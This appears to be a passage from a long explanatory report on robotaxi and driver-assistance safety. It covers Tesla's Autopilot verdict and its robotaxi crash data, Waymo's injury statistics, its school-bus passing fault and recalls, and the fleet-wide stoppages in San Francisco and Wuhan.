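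In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Those amounts imply total compensatory damages of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million to punish Tesla, bringing the award against the company to about $243 million. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*.

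Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber and other business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. They object that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

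That objection is less convincing because NHTSA found that Tesla's checks on drivers were weaker than those of its peers, though the agency made the comparison after the crash.

In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, argues more narrowly that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. But punitive damages depend on how badly a company behaved, and a company can behave very badly while causing a third of the harm, so the main dispute is whether Tesla did. If the court upholds the compensatory damages but overturns the punitive ones, a crash like this would cost Tesla less than a fifth as much.

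### From Austin to the Cybercab

Tesla started its robotaxi service for invited passengers in Austin in June 2025, using Model Y cars. An employee sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car. Within weeks, passengers had filmed cars braking abruptly and driving on the wrong side of the road, and NHTSA contacted Tesla, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Tesla later opened the service to the public and in 2026 began running some cars without an employee on board to monitor them.

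Tesla's remote staff sometimes drive the cars themselves, which goes beyond remote assistance. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Robotaxi Rear-Ended While Stopped at Stop Sign, NHTSA Filing Shows* describes a January 2026 incident in which a monitor in a stationary robotaxi asked for help, and a remote operator took control and drove it into a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Driving over a mobile connection is harder than answering a request for advice, because the operator sees less than a driver in the car would, and sees it after a delay.

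On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying the public in a small number of Cybercabs, two-seat cars with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and Tesla declared that the Cybercab meets all the federal safety standards that apply to it. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of the evidence behind that declaration. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on its own decisions that certain standards do not apply.

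Some such decisions are surely reasonable, since a car with no driver does not need a driver's mirror, but others could remove a protection that passengers still need. An audit is a request for evidence and does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect. It covers how Tesla built and certified the Cybercab, not how it drives, so a car that drives badly could still pass.

Three weeks after the launch, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner included three links to videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the agency began evaluating the petition on 9 October. The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

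### Crashes and miles that do not match

By mid-November 2026, NHTSA's crash data included 43 reports involving Tesla robotaxis, up from 22 in July. The count comes from AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. AutoGuide wrote that article with AI and then edited it, but UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* gives the same number, citing Electrek. In its 21 October safety report, Tesla claimed 3.11 million driverless miles since January without an injury.

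The two figures cover different driving, so the result of dividing one by the other, a crash every 72,000 miles, means very little.

| Figure | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 43 robotaxi crash reports | Cars with and without a monitor, since 2025 | Cybercabs tested with a driver at the wheel |
| 4 crashes of Cybercabs tested with a driver | One at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia | Any account of what happened |
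| 3.11 million miles | Driverless miles from January to mid-October 2026 | Miles with a monitor, and all test Cybercabs |

Tesla reports the test cars' crashes under driver assistance, along with those of ordinary owners, and withholds the descriptions as confidential business information. Both Cybercab crashes that caused injuries are in that group. Jacobs noted in *Tesla's Robotaxis are already crashing in Austin* that Tesla also blacked out most details of its early robotaxi crashes, while Waymo publishes much fuller accounts. Without a description, outsiders cannot tell whether a robotaxi hit another car or was hit by one.

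Most of the robotaxi crashes with available details were trivial. The median speed just before the crash was 1 mph, and the highest was 29 mph. In one, a pickup truck ran into the back of a Cybercab that had stopped in traffic. In another, a Cybercab with a monitor on board drove into a large water-filled pothole at 5 mph. Human drivers seldom report bumps like these, so comparing the total with police statistics makes Tesla look worse than it is.

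In the best-known early comparison, Jacobs reported nine Tesla robotaxi crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or one every 55,000 miles. He compared this with one every 200,000 miles for human drivers, a figure that allows for some unreported crashes. Chance alone would not easily explain a gap that large, even with only nine crashes. Differences in what people report might explain part of it, but every car also carried a monitor who could step in, so the software alone might have done worse.

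Tesla's claim of no injuries is more informative than the crash count, because people report injuries more reliably. At the injury rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause an average of 2.4 injuries in 3.11 million miles and would have about a 9 per cent chance of causing none. Tesla's result is encouraging, but it falls short of the usual 95 per cent standard, and Tesla kept to low-speed streets, where injuries are probably milder.

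The result also depends on which miles are counted. Two robotaxi crashes in 2025 caused minor injuries, but both cars had safety monitors. Including those two injuries and the first half-million miles gives two injuries in 3.6 million miles, compared with about 2.8 for human drivers over the same distance. On this rough count, Tesla's robotaxis seem to injure people about as often as ordinary drivers do. None of these figures covers the fast roads that Tesla would need to use for airport trips.

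### What Musk and his shareholders stand to gain

In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award that could give Musk about 12 per cent of the company's shares over ten years. The award has twelve parts, and to earn each one he has to raise Tesla's market value to a set level, from $2 trillion for the first to $8.5 trillion for the last, and meet one of twelve operating goals. Eight of the goals are profit levels. The other four are 20 million cars delivered, 10 million active FSD subscriptions, one million robots delivered and one million robotaxis in commercial operation. NHTSA put the robotaxi fleet at about 1,000 in October 2026.

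The goals in Musk's award do not include safety. A scandal that lowered the share price would still cost him a great deal, so the award gives him some reason for caution. But subscriptions count toward the award whether or not drivers watch the road, and a system that seems to need little attention is easier to sell. At Tesla's price of $99 a month, 10 million subscriptions would bring in $243 million, the size of the Benavides verdict, in about a week.

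Musk has promoted FSD in ways that are hard to reconcile with Tesla's warnings. When a user asked whether he could text while using it, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." He also posted that FSD can operate in all conditions and shared a video of a driver making espresso. In its July letter, NHTSA lists 15 such statements by Musk and Tesla and asks whether each is accurate. The chief executive's reply about texting weakens Tesla's argument that inattentive drivers are misusing the product.

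Nobody knows exactly how much of Tesla's market value depends on autonomy, because investors price the company as a whole. ARK Invest, a fund manager that owned Tesla shares, forecast in 2024 that robotaxis would make up nearly 90 per cent of Tesla's value by 2029. That estimate is optimistic, but even if autonomy accounted for only half of a $1 trillion valuation, shareholders would lose $5 billion if news made investors 1 per cent less confident in it. That is about twenty times the Benavides verdict. Tesla therefore has a strong reason to launch early and to disclose as little as it can about crashes.

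### A death in Vallejo

At about 2:35 a.m. on 22 October 2026, a Tesla hit and killed a 71-year-old man who was walking across Interstate 80 in Vallejo, California. The 26-year-old driver stayed at the scene, told officers that the car had been in full self-driving mode, and gave them video from its dashboard camera. According to the highway patrol's preliminary account, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway*, the car was doing about 70 mph in the second lane when the man walked in from the right shoulder. The brakes came on and the car swerved left, but its right front hit him. A second vehicle then appears to have run over him as he lay in the road, and its driver did not stop.

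The early reports do not establish that FSD was on, because they rely on the driver's word. The video shows the car braking and steering, but it is unclear from the police account whether the software or the driver did this. If the driver braked, the software may not have detected the man at all, but if the software braked, it did at least part of what Tesla sells it to do.

It is also unclear whether anyone could have stopped in time. The man must have crossed at least one lane before he reached the Tesla's, which takes about three seconds at walking pace. The car would have covered roughly 300 feet in that time, just enough to stop if hard braking began within a second. But headlights often don't reveal a person in dark clothes from that far away. Radar might have helped, since the radar on Uber's car detected Elaine Herzberg in the dark from even farther away.

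Data from the car should show who braked and when, but Tesla usually has it first. In June, a Model 3 crashed into a home in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver told deputies that he had been using driver assistance. Three days later, Tesla's Elluswamy posted that the driver had pressed the accelerator and kept pressing it after the crash (Jacobs, *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*). He may well be right, but investigators had not confirmed his account.

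The federal crash report may add little. Carmakers must report a fatal crash if driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a report that the system was engaged does not show that it caused the crash. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, writes that after a Tesla crossed a median in New Jersey and killed a man, the company reported that driver assistance was on but withheld the details. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found that records of three more deaths were also redacted. The Vallejo police did have the video, because the driver gave it to them.

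## Waymo: a good average record and repeated failures near school buses

Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. But in autumn 2025 they began driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, and some still did so after Waymo said it had fixed the software. Outsiders can examine Waymo's record more closely than Tesla's because Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes.

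### Fewer injuries than human drivers

Waymo's own researchers published the first large comparison in 2024 and a longer one in 2025, both in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the first paper, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* (2025) summarises the second. Swiss Re, which insures insurance companies, worked with Waymo on a study of claims, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, presented its study in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The newest figures, up to June 2026, come from Waymo's safety web page.

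| Who did the analysis | Driverless miles | Human benchmark | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo researchers, 2024 | 7.1 million | Human crash rates from earlier research | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer with an injury |
| Waymo researchers, 2025 | 56.7 million | Police-reported crashes in the same areas | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries |
| Swiss Re with Waymo, 2024 | 25.3 million | Insurance claims against human drivers | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
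| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026 | 50 million | 222 billion human miles in the same places and years | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer with an injury |
| Waymo, 2026 | 271 million | Police-reported crashes in the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives | 82% fewer crashes with an injury, 95% fewer with a serious injury or death |

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with about 58 expected at the rate for human drivers. They had been in 183 crashes that caused any injury, compared with about 1,024 expected. These counts include crashes that were entirely the other driver's fault.

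The insurers' study is the most useful check because Waymo did not carry it out. Robotaxi companies have to report scrapes that a human driver would never mention to the police, so IIHS researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies and kept the 22 per cent that they judged a reasonable person would have reported. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo without a human driver, a rate of 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. The study still depends on Waymo for the crash reports and mileage, and it has no rates for other companies because they did not publish their mileage.

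Waymo's cars were 91 per cent less likely than human drivers to run into the back of another vehicle, but only 40 per cent less likely to be hit from behind. Rear-end collisions account for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes. A self-driving car has limited control over whether the driver behind hits it, though it can avoid braking unnecessarily.

### Objections to the comparison

Streetsblog USA (2026) objected to the IIHS study because, like Koopman, it considers the average human driver too low a standard. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Swiss Re also compared Waymo with drivers of newer cars and found that Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims. Even if careful drivers had half the average injury rate, Waymo's would be about 64 per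 cent lower than theirs.

Waymo says there are no public data for comparing its cars with human taxi drivers across many kinds of crash. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) did compare total crashes in San Francisco, using the records of human Uber drivers. Over about a million miles, Waymo had a somewhat lower crash rate than the Uber drivers, while Cruise had a much higher one. Waymo's record is therefore weak evidence of how safe another company's cars are.

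Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies between cities mainly because the human benchmark does. Its injury crash rate is 90 per cent below the benchmark in San Francisco and 65 per cent below it in Los Angeles, but its cars have similar rates in the two cities, at 0.67 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles. The human benchmarks are 6.71 and 2.49. Waymo raises the benchmark where its cars spend more time in dense, crash-prone districts, and also to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the overall reduction would be about 74 per cent.

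A local benchmark is fairer to Waymo than a national average, which includes quiet rural roads and motorways, leaves out unreported injuries, and spreads each two-car crash over the miles of both cars. IIHS got nearly the same result for injuries with a local benchmark of its own. Against the national average that Kalra and Paddock used, 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes would look only slightly better. A local benchmark would also help Tesla, which had two injuries in about 3.6 million miles. Human drivers would have about 12 over the same distance at the rate in Waymo's Austin benchmark.

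Robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* points out that nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes that IIHS counted. Waymo answers that an airbag inflates whether or not the car has a passenger, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated are also down by 82 per cent. Empty seats cannot explain that fall in severe impacts.

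Austin is the exception in AutoGuide's title. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate there was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but Waymo had only just started in the city, so the sample was small. Waymo later reported an injury crash rate 84 per cent below the benchmark, based on 21 million miles in Austin.

A more lasting limitation is that the figures cover a narrow range of driving. Waymo compares only surface streets, because it has driven too few miles on freeways, and none of its cities gets much snow. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) add that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo also combines the results of every software version since it began driverless service. As it says, separating the versions would make the results less certain, but a combined figure can hide a version that performs badly.

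Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. Even with no deaths in 271 million miles, it could only just show that its death rate was below the American average, and it doesn't state whether anyone died in its three most serious crashes. But its death rate would equal the human one only if those crashes were about 19 times as likely to kill as serious crashes involving human drivers. Waymo's researchers also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with their software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo probably reduces deaths on city streets, but it has not proved this, and it has no comparable evidence for freeways.

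### Driving past stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and a stop sign swings out from its side. The rule exists because a child may run out from in front of the bus, where drivers can't see.

In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA, the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus close to children getting off, turned left around it and drove past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October.

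In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software update dated 20 August, which it had installed widely by the middle of September. Its cars were already programmed to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. The update changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software could now classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and make it drive on to clear the path.

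Waymo had good reason to keep its cars out of the way of buses, and better predictions usually make a car safer. Together they became dangerous when the car put staying out of the bus's way ahead of the law that required it to wait. This is the problem Koopman raised about old miles, since tens of millions of miles driven on earlier versions provided no evidence about an interaction that the August update had created.

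Waymo's monitoring staff found a case on 22 September in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo installed a fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. By then the Austin school district had recorded many more violations. In one, a Waymo passed the bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

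The district counted 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district's lawyer wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". The district's police chief told CNN that Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined to stop operating during those hours (Wilkins, 2025, *Waymo’s Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*).

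On 10 December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the repair. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the cars were now "better than human drivers in this important area". Before deciding on the recall, Waymo had looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, but it did not publish that rate or its own. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reported that by 5 December, Austin had recorded its 20th incident, which happened after the repair, and Atlanta's schools had counted six.

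Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault it had found. Some of the other incidents may have had the same cause without leading to a citation, but others may have had a cause that the repair did not address. Because the fleet had already driven 100 million miles, NHTSA considered it likely that similar incidents had happened earlier, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

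### A wrong answer from remote assistance

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three human drivers then passed the bus from behind.

The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another human driver went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB published this account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) and has not yet determined the probable cause.

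The November repair could not have prevented this. It stopped the software from driving on when the path was clear instead of waiting for the bus. In this case the software did wait, and a person gave it permission to go. The NTSB has not explained the agent's mistake. The agent may have had a poor view or answered quickly after seeing other cars drive through.

Waymo could guard against such a mistake by keeping the car stopped until two agents independently tell it to go. A wrong "no" can send the car towards a child, which is far worse than making an empty taxi wait unnecessarily for a minute after a wrong "yes". If each agent wrongly answered "no" once in 100 times, and their errors were unrelated, both would do so once in 10,000. In practice the gain would be smaller, since two people looking at the same poor image may make the same mistake.

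The incident also gives some support to Waymo's comparison with human drivers, because people were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus. But the district can fine a driver who does this, who may then be more careful. A driverless fleet may repeat an error in every city until someone corrects the software or retrains the agents.

### What the recall query can show

NHTSA closed its first school-bus inquiry on 6 November 2026 and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier repair had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents the agency knew about happened after Waymo finished installing the repair. NHTSA has not found that the repair failed, and it treats the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School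 Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

The repair may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty update was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and schools were open for perhaps 36 of the 50 weeks that followed. At an unchanged weekly rate, about four-fifths of all incidents would have come after the repair. If only slightly more than half did, the weekly rate fell by nearly three-quarters, and the rate per mile fell by more if the cars also drove further each week. Nobody can tell whether the rate fell unless NHTSA publishes the monthly counts and the miles driven.

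Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That period includes around 20 weeks of school, and the fault had led to 12 citations in seven weeks in 2025, so the improvement is probably real. But a violation leads to a citation only if the bus has a camera and the district acts on the footage. The citations also did not stop until at least three and a half months after the repair.

### A child hit in Santa Monica

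On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during school drop-off. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), and suffered minor injuries.

HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026) reports that the girl was nine and the car had been travelling at about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. Waymo said the car braked hard and had slowed to less than 6 mph when it hit her. Using its own model, Waymo estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same position would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the software's fast reaction spared her a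 much worse injury.

The comparison assumes an approach speed of 17 mph, but a careful person might have driven more slowly past double-parked cars outside a school. Braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed, so the Waymo could have stopped completely from just under 16 mph in the distance it took to slow from 17 to 6 mph. From 10 mph, it could have stopped with several feet to spare.

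NHTSA is also asking whether the car drove with appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It will also examine what the car did after the impact. The NTSB has opened its own investigation, and both appear to still be open.

### Floods and closed freeways

One software update introduced the school-bus fault, but Waymo's floodwater recall covers software going back to March 2022, in its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The floodwater weakness had apparently existed for four years before the San Antonio accident exposed it. The restrictions Waymo imposed the day of the accident did not prevent the Atlanta incidents that led it to suspend rides in six cities in May.

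A similar sequence followed on freeways. In the spring, Waymo cars entered closed construction zones. Waymo told NHTSA (2026) that it then took its fleet off freeways, began updating the software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because of a series of such incidents, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide.

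On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall because its cars may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving. It had no remedy ready. The same day, it also filed a recall over how its cars behave at intersections where police direct traffic. One car followed an officer's directions, then had a collision after something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

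Very few of these failures affect Waymo's safety statistics, because its comparison counts crashes and leaves out freeways. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone isn't counted, nor are the cars that blocked streets during San Francisco's power cut.

### How a good average can hide a dangerous situation

Suppose that human drivers have 400 injury crashes per 100 million miles and a driverless fleet has 80. Both meet a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles. Human drivers illegally pass one in 100 of these buses, and the fleet illegally passes one in 20. One in 1,000 illegal passes injures a child.

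| Invented figures, per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|
| All injury crashes | 400 | 80 |
| Stopped school buses met | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Illegal passes | 200 | 1,000 |
| Children injured at a bus | 0.2 | 1 |

The fleet is 80 per cent safer than human drivers overall, but five times as dangerous to a child getting off a bus. Matching human drivers near buses would prevent 0.8 injuries per 100 million miles. This would hardly change the fleet's average, so a company that tracked only the average would have no reason to notice the problem.

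The problem would also take very long to detect from crash records. The fleet would have to drive 300 million miles before chance became an unlikely explanation for the injuries. By then it would have injured three children on average, compared with 0.6 for human drivers. Counting illegal passes would expose the problem much sooner. In one million miles, the fleet would meet 200 buses and illegally pass about ten of them, compared with two for human drivers.

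The example assumes that an illegal pass is equally dangerous whoever is driving. Waymo disputes this, pointing out in its recall filing that the car's sensors and its ability to avoid pedestrians still worked while it drove past a bus. If the fleet were one-tenth as likely as a person to hit a child during a pass, it would injure half as many children as human drivers do, despite its violations. A driverless car reacts faster than a person and doesn't look at a phone. But in Santa Monica, a Waymo with working sensors could not stop in time for a child who ran out from behind a large vehicle, and a school bus hides children in the same way.

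### Whether gradual expansion was enough

Waymo has expanded gradually. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and added San Francisco two years later. Los Angeles followed in 2023, and Austin got a limited service the year after that. Gradual expansion is a good way to catch frequent failures, because they show up while the fleet is small. Waymo's low injury rate over 271 million miles is strong evidence that it didn't release a generally dangerous car.

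The approach works less well against rare failures, partly because the expansion is no longer slow. Waymo took until July 2025 to drive its first 100 million miles without a human driver, but it drove the latest 100 million in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a fault that occurs once in a million miles will happen about four times a week. Waymo also updates software across its fleet much faster than it enters new cities, so a fault can reach places where its cars have performed well for years.

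Waymo could probably have found the school-bus fault before September 2025. School buses are common and the law about them is simple, so engineers could have simulated a bus stopped for several minutes with its lights flashing and checked that the car stayed stopped. So of the three possibilities, the best fit for the original failure is that Waymo did not look carefully enough. By early December, Waymo knew that an incident had happened after the repair and kept its cars running during school hours, which is closer to releasing a system with a known failure mode.

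Waymo's same-day restrictions after the San Antonio flood show that it could act before it had a software fix. Austin's schools had asked for a similar temporary restriction, but it would have been more expensive because it would have kept the cars off the road for about eight hours every school day. Waymo could have offered a narrower restriction, such as requiring any car that stopped for a school bus to wait until the bus had left.

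Waymo's expansion looks careful for overall crash risk. For school buses, the August update was a premature deployment, because Waymo lacked adequate evidence of how the new software behaved around them. Releasing an update to part of the fleet first provides that evidence only if those cars meet enough school buses and someone records what the cars do. The August software took about four weeks to come into wide use, and Waymo knows of no school-bus incident from that time. With the invented figures above, a tenth of a fleet driving 2 million miles a week would need five weeks to meet 200 school buses.

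## Robotaxi fleets that stopped all at once: San Francisco, 2025, and Wuhan, 2026

Large numbers of robotaxis stopped in traffic in San Francisco on the evening of 20 December 2025, and in the Chinese city of Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. By contrast, when a faulty software update made Waymo's cars pass school buses in more than one city, they did so in separate incidents.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or event disables many machines together. The cars in a robotaxi fleet share software, maps, a mobile network and remote assistance staff, so a problem with any of these can affect them all. Human drivers share much less. A power cut can cause jams among them too, but each driver decides when to cross a junction where the traffic lights are out, without waiting for remote staff to respond.

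### The same average, a much worse day

Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping in traffic on any given day. If their faults are independent, one car stopping doesn't make the others any more likely to stop. If the cars instead share a single fault, there is a one-in-1,000 chance each day that all of them stop, and otherwise none do.

| Invented figures | Independent faults | One shared fault |
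|---|---|---|
| Average stoppages per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without any stoppage, out of 1,000 | About 368 | About 999 |
| Chance of ten or more stoppages on a given day | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Worst day in 1,000 days | Usually 5 or 6 cars | 1,000 cars if the fault strikes, otherwise none |

If tow crews can clear 20 cars an hour, they need less than 20 minutes on the worst day with independent faults. They need 50 hours after the shared fault, and the stopped cars would also be in their way. A company that published only its average number of stoppages would report the same figure for both fleets.

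### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

The San Francisco stoppage began when a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. But sometimes a car asks remote assistance to confirm that it may go, and waits until somebody answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced this check as a precaution in its early days and that it had worked in smaller outages.

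Waymo (2026) wrote in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission that it detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. it began calling some cars back because its own buildings had lost power. Around 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and cars waited at junctions for replies. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

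Nine minutes earlier, Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that one of her cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit (2026). He sent five such messages in three hours. At 8:24 p.m. she replied that all the locations were clear. Waymo's staff had cleared them before 7 p.m. but had not told him.

Waymo had 829 cars driving in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its account of a March 2026 city hearing, but that figure counts stops, and many cars must have stopped more than once. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96 per cent of all the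 stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in 63 cases.

The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so fewer than one in four crossings can have involved a long stop. Even so, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city buses were also stuck behind Waymos.

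Waymo has a hotline for emergency services that need a car moved. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times that day, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller waited 53 minutes. Waymo blamed the hotline delays on the same surge in requests that it blamed for the stalled cars. The robotaxis also blocked one another. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, suggested that such a jam may be hard to clear if remote staff deal with each car separately, because some cars have to move before others can.

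The check is a sensible precaution for a single car, since entering a dark junction at the wrong moment can kill someone and waiting two minutes does little harm. But when hundreds of cars wait, they block streets that ambulances need. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks the cars would have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without the check. Whether he is right depends on how often the staff told a car not to go, which Waymo did not give in its filing. Koopman saw the problem as a failure of operational management rather than of the driving software, according to Fortune (2025).

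The evidence supports Koopman. Waymo knew that its cars asked for help at dark signals, and it knew how large its fleet had become. It could have used these facts to estimate how many requests a large outage would produce, so it seems not to have looked carefully enough.

Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a whole district as blacked out, so that its cars there ask for help less often. It told the city that it had given its hotline staff more training and now ranks problems by urgency. In May 2026, at the request of the commission's staff, it supplied information on protecting riders during operational disruptions (CPUC, 2026). But Waymo argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address in its new rules.

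Waymo was slow to release figures. In January its representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company claimed that the number of stoppages was confidential, but published it three weeks later. At the March hearing it still declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote staff it has per car, or when it would have enough capacity to answer faster.

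On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. Waymo had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before suspending service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. That was a better response than in the power cut, when Waymo waited until cars were blocking junctions. Several cars still got stuck in the water and caused traffic jams, Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

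### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, Wuhan's police began receiving calls about Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis blocking roads, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic officer said that at least 100 had stopped, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Estimates of Baidu's fleet in the city range from about 400 cars (星岛头条, *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照*, 2026) to more than 1,000 (Singh, *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*), so perhaps a tenth to a quarter of the fleet stopped. The other cars may not have had the fault or may not have been on the road.

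The doors opened, but some of the cars had stopped on busy elevated roads where passengers were afraid to get out. One man, surnamed Lu, told reporters that he sat between fast-moving lorries for nearly two hours and that the emergency button did not connect him to anyone. Sometime after 10 p.m. his car drove itself to the side of the road, but he stayed inside until police and company staff arrived around 11. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* includes his account and that of a woman who got away only because a traffic officer happened to pass, and who still had to pay her fare. Another passenger reached customer service within seconds and got out. The police reported no injuries, though several news outlets mention rear-end collisions.

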